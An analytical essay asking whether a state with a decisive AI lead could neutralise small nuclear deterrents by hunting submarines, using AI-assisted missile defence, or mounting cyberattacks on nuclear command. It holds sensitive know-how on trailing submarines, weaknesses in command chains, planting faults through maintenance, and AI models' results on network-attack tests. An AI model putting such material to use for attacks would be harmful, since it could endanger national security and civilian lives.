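The reassuring studies could not have revealed a secret breakthrough, which is a good reason to distrust them. Sanchez relied on unclassified literature, and the Pentagon reviewed Stefanick's article before publication. The United States had such a breakthrough during the Cold War. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, told interviewers that his side could "do a body count and know exactly where they were", referring to Soviet missile submarines. American attack submarines followed those at sea, and he felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet force at very short notice.

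Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American intelligence tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles much better than most scholars had assumed. A force that looks secure can therefore be vulnerable for years. The Soviet Union recovered by building quieter boats and keeping them in defended waters near home, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its old acoustic advantage over Russia or China. Unlike Britain, the Soviet Union also had silos and bombers while its submarines were exposed.

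The Americans tracked submarines mostly by trailing them, which means following a submarine from the moment it leaves port. A trailing vessel doesn't have to search the open ocean, so the submarine loses most of the protection that the ocean's size gives it.

### One boat and a known way out

British missile submarines sail from Faslane, on the Clyde in western Scotland, and French missile submarines sail from Île Longue, near Brest. Both must pass through narrow coastal waters to reach the deep Atlantic. Stefanick says navies must assume that satellites can see any submarine in port or on the surface, so the AI leader would probably know within hours that a boat had sailed. Cote (2019), in *Invisible Nuclear-Armed Submarines, or Transparent Oceans?*, writes that undersea geography partly determines how well submarines can hide. Geography favors British and French submarines only once they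 reach deep water.

The size of the fleet matters most. To trail every Chinese or Russian missile submarine, the United States would need a large part of its force of about 50 attack submarines, which it also wants for protecting carriers and sinking ships. Trailing the one British boat on patrol might take two or three attack submarines. It would also take fewer drones. A drone that could follow the boat for twelve days would need about fifteen replacements to cover a six-month patrol, plus others travelling to meet it. This is a far smaller task than filling the Atlantic with drones, although each handover would still require a signal that the submarine might hear and a replacement fast enough to catch up.

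British patrols have recently lasted about six months, while French ones usually last around ten weeks. Longer patrols give a hunter fewer departures to exploit and let Britain concentrate its protection on each one. But a hunter that manages to trail a British boat could follow it for months before another replaces it. Long patrols also delay repairs, and Stefanick considers maintenance very important to staying quiet, since worn machinery makes more noise.

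The British and French navies can hide their submarines from each other. In 2009 the missile submarines HMS *Vanguard* and *Le Triomphant* collided in the Atlantic, which suggests that neither heard the other in time, even at very close range. The collision may also mean that the two navies had chosen similar waters, in which case an AI system trained on seabed maps, weather and past patrols could narrow the search. In the table, cutting the search area to a tenth helps the hunter as much as having ten times as many submarines. But one collision is weak evidence of a pattern, and a navy that suspects it has one can choose its patrol areas at random.

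Israel's diesel-electric submarines are very quiet on batteries, but they have to come near the surface to run their engines and recharge, which makes noise and exposes a mast that radar can see. The newer ones can also make power without outside air, so they can stay down for weeks instead of days. The eastern Mediterranean is small and busy, so an attacker has less water to search but more ships to tell apart from the submarine. Cruise missiles have a much shorter range than the ballistic missiles on British and French submarines, so an Israeli submarine would have to sail much closer to a distant target. If Israel does store its warheads ashore in peacetime, an attacker could destroy them without finding a submarine.

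### What a small navy can do about it

The main defense against trailing is a procedure that Cold War analysts called delousing. The departing submarine passes through water full of friendly sensors, while aircraft, ships or other submarines check for anyone behind it. The hunter has to follow the submarine through this water, so the defender knows where to look. Divers or robots can also inspect the hull for tracking devices, and drones can survey the exit route for mines or other new objects on the seabed.

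A defender can also make searching more dangerous for the hunter. Stefanick treats the search as a race in which each side looks for the other. If the defender's sensors tend to find a hunter three times as quickly as the hunter finds the submarine, they will find the hunter first in three cases out of four. Seabed sensors and cheap drones suit this work because they can recharge near home and do not all have to be silent.

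A small navy could also use decoys. A simple one plays a looped recording of a real submarine. Rubin, a Russian design bureau, advertises an underwater drone with a range of about 1,400 km that can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail, though it is unclear whether the drone is in service. Nine convincing decoys and one real submarine would give a hunter ten targets to follow. Generative AI could make decoys more lifelike, but a state that leads in AI and has good recordings might also learn to tell them from real submarines.

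Britain and France could keep their missile submarines in defended waters near home, as Russia and China do. Their missiles could still reach many targets from there. But the submarines would have less room to hide, and their escorts would have to stay close to them. Each navy has only about half a dozen attack submarines, some always in maintenance, and needs them for other work.

Britain and France are already short of ships and aircraft to protect their missile submarines, and Britain has relied more on allies. It retired its maritime patrol aircraft in 2010 and had none until 2020. In the meantime it asked allies, including the United States, to send aircraft to look for suspected Russian submarines near Scotland. It now has nine American-built P-8 patrol aircraft. France kept its patrol aircraft throughout and uses its own frigates, minehunters and attack submarines to protect missile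 submarines leaving their base at Île Longue. Both countries still benefit from allied tracking of Russian submarines heading into the Atlantic, including by American seabed listening systems and Norwegian sensors. Without that warning, they could still check for threats along the routes out of their bases, but they would have to do it more often and would know less about what might be waiting outside.

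## Could AI-enabled missile defence stop a small retaliatory strike?

A submarine that evades detection still has to get its warheads past any missile defences. A state leading in AI that could shoot down almost everything one submarine fired would have much less need to find it. Britain and France have faced a smaller version of this problem since the Soviet Union put interceptors around Moscow, and each of their solutions took about ten years.

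### Moscow's interceptors and Chevaline

The Moscow system entered service in the early 1970s. Its interceptor, which NATO called Galosh, had a range of about 350 km and carried a nuclear warhead of two to three megatons, so it didn't need to hit its target directly. An arms treaty limited the Soviet Union to 100 interceptors around the city.

Each British Polaris missile carried three warheads, but they flew close together towards one target, and a single Galosh interceptor might destroy all three. A submarine's 16 missiles therefore produced only 16 clusters, and the defenders had six interceptors for each. Britain could not solve the problem by aiming at other cities, because the Moscow criterion required it to be able to destroy Moscow.

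British officials began studying answers in 1970. Keeping a second submarine on patrol would have doubled the number of warheads, but it required a fleet of at least five submarines. The Royal Navy wanted Poseidon, a newer American missile with ten or more warheads. In 1973, Edward Heath's government decided to keep Polaris and rebuild the missile's front end, in a project called Chevaline.

Chevaline removed one of each missile's three warheads and used the weight saved for penetration aids, the decoys and other devices that help warheads get past defences. One of the remaining warheads stayed on the missile's upper stage, and the other rode on a small manoeuvring carrier that released 27 decoys around the path of both. Engineers hardened the warheads against the radiation from a Galosh explosion and disguised them to look like the decoys on radar.

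The defenders would have seen 464 objects in a full salvo, 32 of them warheads. If they could not tell the objects apart and each interceptor destroyed one, 100 interceptors would have stopped about seven warheads and let 25 through. A megaton explosion could destroy several objects at once, which is why the carrier spread them out and why the hardening mattered. The extra equipment cut the missile's range from about 4,600 km to 3,600 km, so the submarine had less sea to hide in.

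The government made the main funding decision on Chevaline in 1974, on an estimate of £240 million. Pym did not tell the House of Commons about the project until January 1980, when he put the cost at about £1,000 million, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of debates. A week later he refused to break the figure down by year because that would have hinted at the timetable (Hansard 1980). A defence minister blamed inflation and the difficulty of work "at the frontiers of technology", while a Labour peer complained that ministers had concealed the project from both Houses (Hansard 1982). British prices more than doubled between 1974 and 1980, which explains much but not all of the increase.

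The upgrade cost roughly 60% as much as the force it was meant to preserve. Chevaline and a set of new rocket motors cost about £2,000 million in 1984–85 prices, according to Hansard (1985). The same answer gives the original Polaris programme as £330 million, or roughly £3,300 million after the suggested price adjustment of about ten times.

Chevaline entered service in the summer of 1982 (Hansard, 1983), twelve years after the first studies and eight after the funding decision. No one ever tested it against a real defence. Michael Heseltine, a later defence secretary, told MPs that it would be inadequate against the defences he expected around Moscow in the mid-1990s, unless Soviet improvements fell well short of expectations (Hansard). Trident had replaced it by 1996. Britain had therefore spent £1,000 million to be confident, for about fourteen years, of getting through one fixed defence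 whose size a treaty limited.

### France's missiles, one version at a time

France started with less and received more American help than it admitted. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr 2011) dates the first French request for American help with missiles to December 1969. By the summer of 1973 the defence minister, Robert Galley, was asking for help with hardened warheads and with putting several warheads on one missile, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*. Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, signed an interim directive that allowed the Pentagon to share general hardening technology and information on Soviet missile defences. In June 1975 President Ford also authorised sharing information on multiple warheads.

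*Between iconoclasm and historiographic leap* (2026), the blog Omelette nucléaire's reading of declassified Franco-American talks, reports that the French official Jean Blancard told the Americans that the submarine missile due in 1976 would carry penetration aids but no chaff (clouds of metal strips that confuse radar). The blog infers that the missile, probably the M20, carried inflatable decoys.

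Multiple warheads took longer to field, arriving with the M4 missile twelve years after Galley's request. France first flew the M4 in November 1980 and fired it 14 times before it entered service in 1985, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The M4 forced a defender to stop several warheads per missile. It also outranged the M20, which gave the submarines more room to operate. Its successor, the M45, added a new warhead, more penetration aids and a range of 6,000 km.

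France now improves a single missile, the M51, through successive versions. The first entered service in 2010 and the third, the M51.3, on 24 October 2025. The manufacturer, ArianeGroup (2025), says development took ten years and stayed within budget. The missile passed its qualification flight in November 2023, and checks of performance and nuclear safety took almost two more years. Theatrum Belli's *Le missile M51.3 entre en service* (2025) says a redesigned third stage adds several hundred kilometres of range. A notice reposted in AASSDN's *Un nouveau missile pour les SNLE français* says the M51.3 also carries a new warhead and is needed because adversaries' defences are evolving.

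Naval News' *France's M51.3 Submarine Launched Ballistic Missile enters operational service* (2025) repeats the official claim that the missile is better at penetrating defences. Outsiders cannot check this because France does not publish how its decoys work, which would help a defender defeat them.

### Boost, midcourse and re-entry

A defender can try to stop a ballistic missile in three phases of its flight. The first is the boost phase, the two to five minutes when the engines burn. The missile is then bright, fairly slow and still in one piece, and it has not released any decoys. But an interceptor has to be close by at launch, and a submarine can launch from almost anywhere in a very large ocean.

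In the midcourse phase the warheads coast through space, for up to about twenty minutes on a long flight. The defender has more time, but decoys work best in this phase. A balloon and a heavy warhead released together follow the same path, because no air slows the balloon.

In the last minute or so of flight, air resistance reveals which objects are warheads because it slows light decoys more. American officials raised this weakness when Britain chose decoys over Poseidon. But interceptors that rely on this effect have only seconds to hit a warhead and can protect only a small area, so a country would need batteries around every city it wanted to save.

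AI could help at each stage by reacting faster and by assigning interceptors to targets. The largest gain would probably come in midcourse, where software could combine an object's radar shape, temperature and tumbling motion to tell warheads from decoys. Suppose a submarine sends 40 warheads and 360 decoys against 120 interceptors that never miss. A defender who cannot tell them apart hits about 12 warheads, and 28 arrive. If software recognises 95 per cent of the warheads and mistakes 10 per cent of the decoys for warheads, the defender has only 74 objects to shoot at, and about two warheads arrive.

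No one knows whether software could do so well against British or French decoys. The software would need examples to learn from, and a defender sees these decoys only in occasional test flights, if at all. A designer can also make the warhead resemble a decoy, as Chevaline's engineers did, instead of perfecting the decoy. If both are inside identical balloons at the same temperature, the sensors may receive no signal that distinguishes them, in which case better software would not help.

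Decoys are not easy to make either. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* questions the old assumption that any missile power can quickly build effective countermeasures, because defenders now have more experience of intercepting missiles in combat. The doubt applies most to states such as Iran and North Korea. Britain and France have worked on countermeasures for half a century, but they designed their penetration aids against defences without advanced AI.

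### Forty warheads against a good defence

The number of warheads that get through depends on the quality of the defence and the size of the salvo. The table uses the 40 warheads on a British boat and the 80 on a French one, and assumes that each interception succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through, of 40 | Chance that at least one of 40 gets through | Chance that at least one of 80 gets through |
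|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 33% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 4% | 8% |

A defence that stopped 90 per cent of 40 warheads would be an extraordinary achievement, but four would still get through. Losing four cities is less than the half-dozen in Gallois's example, but few governments would choose it. Even at 99 per cent, the attacker would have about a one-in-three chance of being hit by at least one warhead, which is a high risk to accept for the sake of conquest.

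The attacker's odds improve quickly if it can also hunt submarines. If it had a 75 per cent chance of sinking the British boat before the boat fires, and a defence that stops 99 per cent of warheads, it would escape unharmed about 92 per cent of the time. That is just above the 91 per cent threshold that Tan's formula gave when the harm from retaliation was ten times the value of the prize, and neither capability would reach it alone.

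Present defences are far weaker. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, counts 44 American interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If the United States fired all of them at 40 warheads with no decoys, about 17 warheads would get through. But with 360 interceptors of the same quality, nine for each warhead, it would have a better than 95 per cent chance of stopping all 40. An AI leader could afford that many, so if it were determined enough, it could stop a British salvo that carried no decoys, even at today's accuracy.

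That calculation assumes the nine shots are independent, but they would not be, mainly because of decoys. If the software mistakes a balloon for a warhead, all nine interceptors may go to the balloon. If the warheads use a kind of disguise that is new to the software, it may misclassify all of them.

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the software can tell warheads from decoys. If it can, the defence stops 99 per cent of the warheads, but otherwise it stops only 25 per cent. On average, it stops about 92 per cent. If each warhead's chance of getting through were independent, a defence with that average would nearly always let through at least one of the 40 warheads. Because the failures share a cause, the attacker instead has a 60 per cent chance that none get through and a 10 per cent chance that about 30 do.

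Tied failures therefore favour a leader who is willing to gamble and deter a cautious one. They also limit what tests can prove. Even a hundred successful interceptions of the leader's own imitation decoys are weak evidence that the system can beat a design that a foreign laboratory has kept secret. Spies could steal that design, so Britain and France have a reason to maintain the kind of secrecy that Parliament resented in Chevaline's case.

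### Interceptors in orbit and the cost-exchange ratio

Missile defence has usually cost more than offence. A warhead only has to fall on a city, while an interceptor has to hit a small object moving at several kilometres a second. The defender needs more than one shot at each warhead and must also pay for radars and satellites. It has to protect many places, but the attacker can concentrate on one. Putting several warheads on each missile made the imbalance worse, because one new missile could force the other side to buy a dozen interceptors.

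Pimpale argues that automated engineering could reverse this by cutting the price of an interceptor to a tenth of the price of his $1 million missile. He expects larger savings on military hardware than on commercial rockets, because more of the price of military hardware goes on paperwork, compliance and staff with security clearances. His longer essay describes a defence with thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit, which he thinks a superpower could buy within a normal defence budget. The orbital interceptors would revive Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from the 1980s that the US government abandoned because of its cost.

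Orbiting interceptors matter for small forces such as Britain's and France's because they can strike a missile during boost, before it can release decoys or other penetration aids.

At any moment, most space-based interceptors are too far from a given launch site to reach a missile in time. The physicist Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has long made this objection to space-based defence, and a rough calculation shows how serious it is. An interceptor that travels at 4 km a second and has two minutes to reach a rising missile can cover 480 km. At an altitude of 500 km, a circle of that radius covers about one eight-hundredth of the shell in which the interceptors orbit. So for every interceptor within reach of a launch, about 800 have to be in orbit, and the true figure is higher because the interceptor must also descend to meet the missile.

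Suppose a British submarine carries its 40 warheads on eight missiles and fires them all from one spot. Firing four interceptors at each missile would require 32 within reach, and therefore about 25,600 in orbit. The next table gives the price of that constellation, excluding launch, sensors and replacements.

| Price of one interceptor | Constellation to stop eight missiles | Cost of countering each extra missile from the same spot |
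|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $256 billion | $32 billion |
| $1 million | $26 billion | $3.2 billion |
| $100,000 | $2.6 billion | $320 million |

The last column undermines Pimpale's simple ratio. A modern submarine missile costs tens of millions of dollars, far more than the $1 million in his example. Even so, if interceptors cost $100,000 each, a hundredth of the starting price, the leader would still pay several times as much to counter an extra missile as the small state would pay to add one.

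Britain might still lose, because a favourable cost ratio helps a state that can keep adding missiles until its opponent gives up, as the superpowers did in the Cold War. A submarine has a fixed number of launch tubes, so a navy that keeps one boat at sea cannot add many missiles in one place. If the leader can spend $26 billion once, it doesn't matter that Britain spent less. A second boat on patrol would make the force harder to find, but unless it fired from near the first, its missiles would face interceptors the leader already had elsewhere in orbit.

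These prices are doubtful. An interceptor that must change its speed by 4 km a second, using an engine with an exhaust speed of about 3 km a second, has to be nearly three-quarters propellant by mass. An interceptor carrying a 50 kg device to hit the missile would therefore weigh at least 190 kg. At a launch price of $1,000 per kilogram, putting it into orbit would cost $190,000, more than Pimpale's price for the whole interceptor. Making design work cheaper would not reduce that mass much. Satellites in low orbits also last only about five years, so the leader would have to replace roughly 5,000 interceptors a year to keep 25,600 in place.

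Official estimates assume much higher prices. President Trump ordered the American programme now known as Golden Dome in January 2025 and put its cost at $175 billion that May. The same month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors alone would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a constellation able to stop only one or two North Korean missiles. That range already reflects cheaper launches, which cut the office's earlier figures by more than 30 per cent.

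A tenfold saving would cut that range to $16–54 billion, which the United States or China could easily afford. But that would only buy protection against one or two missiles, and a British or French submarine carries more. So if AI does cut the price of building and launching hardware tenfold, Pimpale's forecast is plausible as a claim about what a superpower could afford against a small force. It is much less convincing against Russia or China, which can fire hundreds of missiles.

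No one has yet shown that such a constellation would work. It would have to recognise a launch in the Atlantic within seconds and hit missiles that may turn while their engines burn. Pimpale accepts that, however good the AI is, researchers will at some point have to wait for experiments, and testing interceptors against real rockets is slow and expensive. An opponent could also attack the satellites or shorten the time its missiles' engines burn.

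### Aircraft and cruise missiles

Weapons that stay inside the atmosphere avoid interceptors that work only in space. France's ASMPA-R, a nuclear missile carried by Rafale fighters, is one such weapon. Janes (2025) reports that the French navy brought it into service in November 2025, two years after the air force. Israel's aircraft, and any nuclear cruise missiles on its submarines, would also avoid these interceptors. Britain has only Trident, a ballistic missile that travels through space.

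These weapons have other weaknesses. The aircraft have to escape an attack on their bases and then fly within a few hundred kilometres of the target, which may mean refuelling on the way. Ordinary air defences can shoot at aircraft and cruise missiles, and AI could make those defences cheaper too. The weapons still help France, because the leader must build a second defence against a different threat and rely on both defences working on the same day.

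Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, recommend this kind of variety for the United States in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They argue that it may be impossible to fix every weakness an AI system might find in existing weapons. They would prepare many different ways of retaliating, including designs that the United States developed but chose not to deploy, and they admit that this could start an arms race. A middle power has fewer such designs and less money to build them.

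### Ten years to adapt

A small state may know how to beat a new defence but be too slow to do it. The table compares the British and French programmes with American ones cited by Generous and colleagues.

| Change | Start | In service | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevaline | Funding decision, 1974 | 1982 | 8 |
| French multiple warheads (M4) | Request for American help, 1973 | 1985 | 12 |
| M51.3 | About 2015 | 2025 | 10 |
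| Modest change to an American warhead | | | About 10 |
| First American Columbia-class missile submarine | Construction, 2020 | Completion due 2031 | 11 |
| Britain's next missile submarine | Construction, 2016 | Early 2030s, on current estimates | About 15 |

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead could acquire a disarming capability in two to five years. A small state that began a ten-year programme on the same day as the leader would therefore be exposed for five to eight years. It could close this gap by using AI in its own design work, but the last two years of the M51.3 programme were spent on validation, safety checks and production, which are hard to speed up.

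Pimpale's estimate is the weakest in this comparison because no country has ever built military hardware on that scale so fast. The leader would have to launch about 14 interceptors a day to reach 25,600 in five years, and other governments would see the launches. Pimpale suggests that weapons in orbit could be disguised as a space data centre, but tens of thousands of satellites with large rocket motors would be hard to explain.

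Small states can also start preparing before the AI lead appears. The United States has already announced its space-based defence, but Pimpale sets his scenario in the mid-2030s, which is about when a programme begun in 2026 on the usual schedule would deliver. France is better placed because it awarded the contract for the next version of its M51 missile, the M51.4, a few weeks before the M51.3 entered service.

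Designers who start early must guess what defences they will face. Chevaline's designers knew where the interceptors were and how many the treaty allowed. An AI leader could retrain its defence software within weeks of seeing a new decoy, while the missiles on a submarine at sea would carry the same decoys until it returned to port.

A period in which a middle power's missiles might not get through can pass without an attack. Britain patrolled for about a decade with missiles that might not have penetrated Moscow's defences, and the Soviet Union did not attack. But other Soviet cities had no such defences, and attacking Britain would also have risked war with the United States. A missile-defence constellation that covered the AI leader's whole territory would leave no undefended cities to target. If the leader were the United States, the middle power would also lose the protection of American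 backing.

The quickest remedy would be to develop and store several kinds of decoy in advance. A navy could then change the decoys on its missiles each time a submarine returned to port, so the leader would not know which kind it had to defeat.

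## Could AI-driven cyberattack cut a small state's nuclear command off from its weapons?

A hidden submarine whose missiles can get past missile defences still needs an order to fire. Britain and France send that order through a small number of people, command posts and radio stations. A state with a decisive AI advantage that could block or corrupt the order might escape retaliation without finding the submarine.

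Outsiders know nuclear command systems mainly through former officials. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who helped run the British system between 2008 and 2014, used only information that was already public in *United Kingdom*. In *France*, Pelopidas (2019) warns that people who know the French system have a duty to hide its weaknesses, so their accounts, even if accurate, cannot be complete.

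### The British order

A state with missiles in silos may have only minutes to decide whether to fire them before an attack destroys them. Britain has a submarine at sea, so its prime minister can wait for proof of an attack. Britain runs a radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire that feeds the American warning network, and it relies on American satellites for the first sign of a launch.

Only the prime minister can order British nuclear weapons to be fired, although in a crisis he or she may name deputies. Officials explain the options, and the prime minister chooses a package of targets. According to Gower, the firing message consists mainly of a code for that package and a launch time, plus any special instructions.

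The prime minister can send the message from several secure sites in and around London. The main one is a bunker deep under the Ministry of Defence, shielded against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Two operators handle the message at every stage. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate it and decode it with two sets of cryptography that match those used in London.

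The message travels by several radio paths, and Gower writes that at least one would survive a devastating nuclear attack. *Special Weapons Command and Control*, an old Federation of American Scientists page, describes a network of very-low-frequency transmitters. Submarines need low frequencies because seawater absorbs radio, and lower frequencies reach deeper. A 20,000-hertz signal loses 63 per cent of its strength every 1.8 metres, while a 76-hertz signal, which the US Navy once used, loses that much about every 29 metres. Britain considered building a transmitter for such low frequencies in Scotland but seems to have dropped the idea. A British submarine therefore has to keep an antenna close to the surface when it listens.

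A British submarine does not reply to an order, because a transmission could give away its position. London therefore can't confirm that the order arrived, but an attacker trying to block it would have no acknowledgement to intercept and would not know whether the attempt had worked.

British missiles have no electronic locks, and each submarine sails with everything it needs to fire. The missiles steer by inertial sensors and the stars, so interfering with GPS would not affect them. If Britain has been destroyed, the captain can complete a long series of checks and then open a sealed letter with the prime minister's last instructions.

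### The French order

The French president would normally give the launch order from the Jupiter command post under the Élysée Palace, or from a mobile post when travelling. The president and the president's personal military chief of staff each hold half of the nuclear code. The head of the armed forces then authenticates the order and passes it on through an operations centre in Paris.

Pelopidas describes three networks. Jupiter connects the president to the head of the armed forces. RAMSES, which is hardened against electromagnetic pulses, carries orders to the nuclear units. SYDEREC is a last resort after a massive nuclear strike, and reportedly relies on inflatable balloons spread around the country. Four naval transmission centres send orders to submarines at very low frequency. Submarines can also use a satellite link, but they have to surface to do so.

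Bruno Tertrais, a French analyst whom Pelopidas quotes, says that no French warhead can detonate without a code and that French submarine captains have never been technically able to launch armed missiles on their own. A British submarine can still fire when it is cut off, but Britain accepts some risk that a crew might fire without orders. A French crew is less able to misuse its weapons, but an attacker who kept the code from reaching the submarine might leave it unable to fire at all. The procedures on board French submarines are secret, so this may overstate the danger.

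In 1974, France lost track of its nuclear codes without any enemy interference. When President Pompidou died that year, his interim successor found that the medallion meant to hold them was empty. According to one general, the strategic air forces received a message to ignore any order from the presidency, because nobody knew where the code was. The story goes that it was in a safe whose combination had changed the week before, and that a locksmith from the intelligence services had to open it. Today authority passes from the president to the prime minister, then to the defence minister, and then to people whose names are secret.

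The table sets out the chain in both countries. Neither government says which parts are digital, so the second column is an inference.

| Step | Probably digital | Duplicated | What Britain and France have less of than the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Radar and satellite data | Radars and satellites, mostly allied | Sensors of their own; neither has warning satellites in service |
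| Decision | Briefings and target lists | Deputies or successors; more than one command post | Command posts far from the capital; no known airborne ones |
| Authentication | Encryption equipment | Two-person checks | Trained and cleared staff |
| Transmission | Message handling at shore stations | Several radio paths | Transmitters and relay aircraft |
| Execution | Navigation and fire control | Several missiles on each boat | Submarines at sea to receive the order |

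The American system is far larger, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, counts over 100 separate command systems in the US Air Force alone. A smaller network has fewer backups but also fewer places for an attacker to get in. Britain's network has shrunk since the Cold War, when NATO commanders could receive some authority over tactical weapons and nuclear and conventional orders shared networks. Rocha (2024) lists new technologies, disinformation and the growing overlap between conventional and nuclear forces among the problems for French command.

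### Where an attacker could interfere

Corrupted warning data could hide a real attack or make leaders believe one is under way. Shanahan, a retired American general, finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command, but he expects AI to spread through the intelligence and planning systems around it. Leaders may then rely on AI errors without knowing AI was involved. An adversary could also circulate forged recordings of political or military leaders.

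A false alarm is less dangerous for Britain than for a state that plans to fire on warning, since British missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. A missed warning would do more harm, because the British prime minister would lose the chance to reach a bunker, France would lose the chance to disperse its aircraft, and neither navy could get another submarine to sea in time.

Orders are harder to forge than warnings, but France may have issued a false order by accident. Pelopidas relates that in 1966 a short circuit put a wartime take-off message on a screen at the Orange air base, and a pilot took off with a nuclear weapon. He ignored the first calls to return because they didn't follow the protocol, and turned back only when he ran short of fuel. The protocol protected him from a fake recall, but it also made him harder to stop. De Gaulle's chief military aide later admitted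 that he had never told the president about the incident.

Crews may also want more than a valid code before they fire. Robert Forsyth, who served as second-in-command of a British Polaris submarine, commented under Gower's report that he and his captain had agreed not to fire without positive signs that Britain was under attack. Gower replied that this was insubordination and had left a hole in British security. A crew that required such signs would be a safeguard against a forged order, but it would also give an attacker a reason to spread confusion about whether the country had been attacked.

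An attacker could try to block real orders by disabling the shore stations. Their very-low-frequency transmitters are large and fixed, so a missile could destroy them more reliably than a hacker could disable them, but a cyberattack could avoid openly starting a war. A French submarine that lost its radio broadcast might also surface to try the satellite link, which would make it much easier to find.

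The slowest method is to tamper with equipment before it goes to sea. Afina, Inverarity and Unal (2020), in *Ensuring Cyber Resilience in NATO's Command, Control and Communication Systems*, stress how hard it is to keep a weapon system secure from design to deployment. They also ask how mixing old infrastructure with new digital parts affects countries that host American nuclear bombs. Chatham House warns in another study that manipulating the American system's hardware or software could make parts of it malfunction.

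Maintenance gives an attacker a similar opening, because technicians connect test equipment and load new software or data. Britain also has to trust American suppliers for the missile and its software. British warheads stay on their missiles for the roughly ten years between a submarine's major refits, so an attacker would have few chances to tamper with the connections between warhead and missile. But a fault planted there might go unnoticed for years, because firing drills end at a simulated launch and so might not trigger it.

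### What AI has done on test networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated network and asked models to attack it from start to finish. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed 3 of 10 runs. In May the figure was 6 of 10. Some of that rise may be luck, since six successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 26 to 88 per cent. Even 88 per cent is below the 91 per cent that an attacker would need, under Tan's formula, when facing damage ten times the value of the prize.

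On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cyber capability. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework reserved that level for models that could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems. OpenAI was judging its own product, but companies have little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that forces them to restrict sales.

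These results show that AI can carry out long attacks on ordinary networks, and that it is getting better at them quickly. A nuclear command network differs in several ways:

- The attacker may have no connection to it, and would need a person or a piece of equipment to carry the attack inside.
- Models learn from public software and documents. Nuclear networks use secret protocols and sometimes very old hardware, for which there may be nothing to learn from.
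- People check the order by hand at several points, and a submarine that only listens gives an attacker no replies to work with.
- A model in a test can fail four times in ten at no cost. An attack on nuclear command has to work at one chosen moment.

Skill gained in attacking one country's system may not help much against another's. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) found that national systems for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are technically dissimilar and follow no common performance standards.

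The test results apply more directly to the systems around the network. Contractors, shipyards and defence ministries use ordinary software, and an AI that broke into enough of their systems could gather manuals, staff lists and maintenance schedules. It might use these to work out the secret network's design well enough to attack it.

### Keeping a way in

An attacker that gets inside has to stay there until the day of the attack, perhaps for years. Suppose the defender has a 5 per cent chance of discovering the intrusion each month. The attacker would then have a 54 per cent chance of still having access after one year, and a 29 per cent chance after two. If better defensive software raised the monthly chance of discovery to 10 per cent, those figures would fall to 28 and 8 per cent. The monthly rates are illustrative, since nobody publishes real ones.

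Discovery of the intrusion could also start the war that the attacker hoped to win with few losses, because the victim cannot easily tell spying from preparation for a strike. A test on the real network carries the same risk, so the attacker would have to rehearse on a model. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that such a model would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real network. AI could build these models faster, but it could not supply facts that no spy had obtained.

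Secret access is also a poor tool for blackmail, because an AI leader that proved it had access would show the victim what to repair. The access is more dangerous if it stays secret, because both sides could then expect to win a confrontation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an adversary had already compromised it.

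### Who gets the best defensive AI

A defender has its own designs and source code, so it can search for flaws with knowledge that an attacker has to steal. To use that advantage, it needs experts with high security clearances and AI about as good as the attacker's. Britain and France have fewer such experts than the United States, and they don't make the leading models.

Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Such limits keep dangerous tools from criminals, but they also let an American company, or the government that regulates it, decide which allies can use the best tools for defence. Even an ally with access might refuse to send details of its nuclear network to a foreign company's computers. It could run an open model on its own machines, but Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind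 the frontier, and military networks may take longer than that to repair.

Britain and France could pool some of this work. They agreed in July 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces more closely. But according to UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*, the British government says the prime minister alone still controls British weapons, so neither country can act as the other's reserve command.

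### What a delay would buy

Blocking orders alone would not disarm Britain, because the submarine would still have its missiles and the means to fire them. The attacker would also have to keep every radio path closed. France is more exposed if its crews need a code from shore, but an outage that ended after a day would only postpone retaliation. To disarm either country by cyberattack alone, the attacker would need a hidden fault in the weapons or launch systems that disabled every submarine at sea. No public evidence shows that anyone can do this.

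A delay is more plausible, and Winter-Levy suggested to 80,000 Hours that it could give an attacker time to track down the remaining weapons. The search formula used earlier for one submarine in 10 million square kilometres of ocean gives a rough idea of how much that time would help the attacker.

| Hunters | Chance of detecting the boat during a one-day delay | During a seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|
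| 10 attack submarines with a 10 km range | 0.5% | 3% |
| 1,000 drones with a 1 km range | 5% | 29% |
| 1,000 drones with a 10 km range | 38% | 97% |

A delay therefore helps an attacker little with today's forces, but a lot if it already has a huge fleet of long-range drones. An attacker already trailing the submarine hardly needs the delay. For French aircraft on the ground, even an hour could be decisive, because missiles might reach their bases before the order to take off did.

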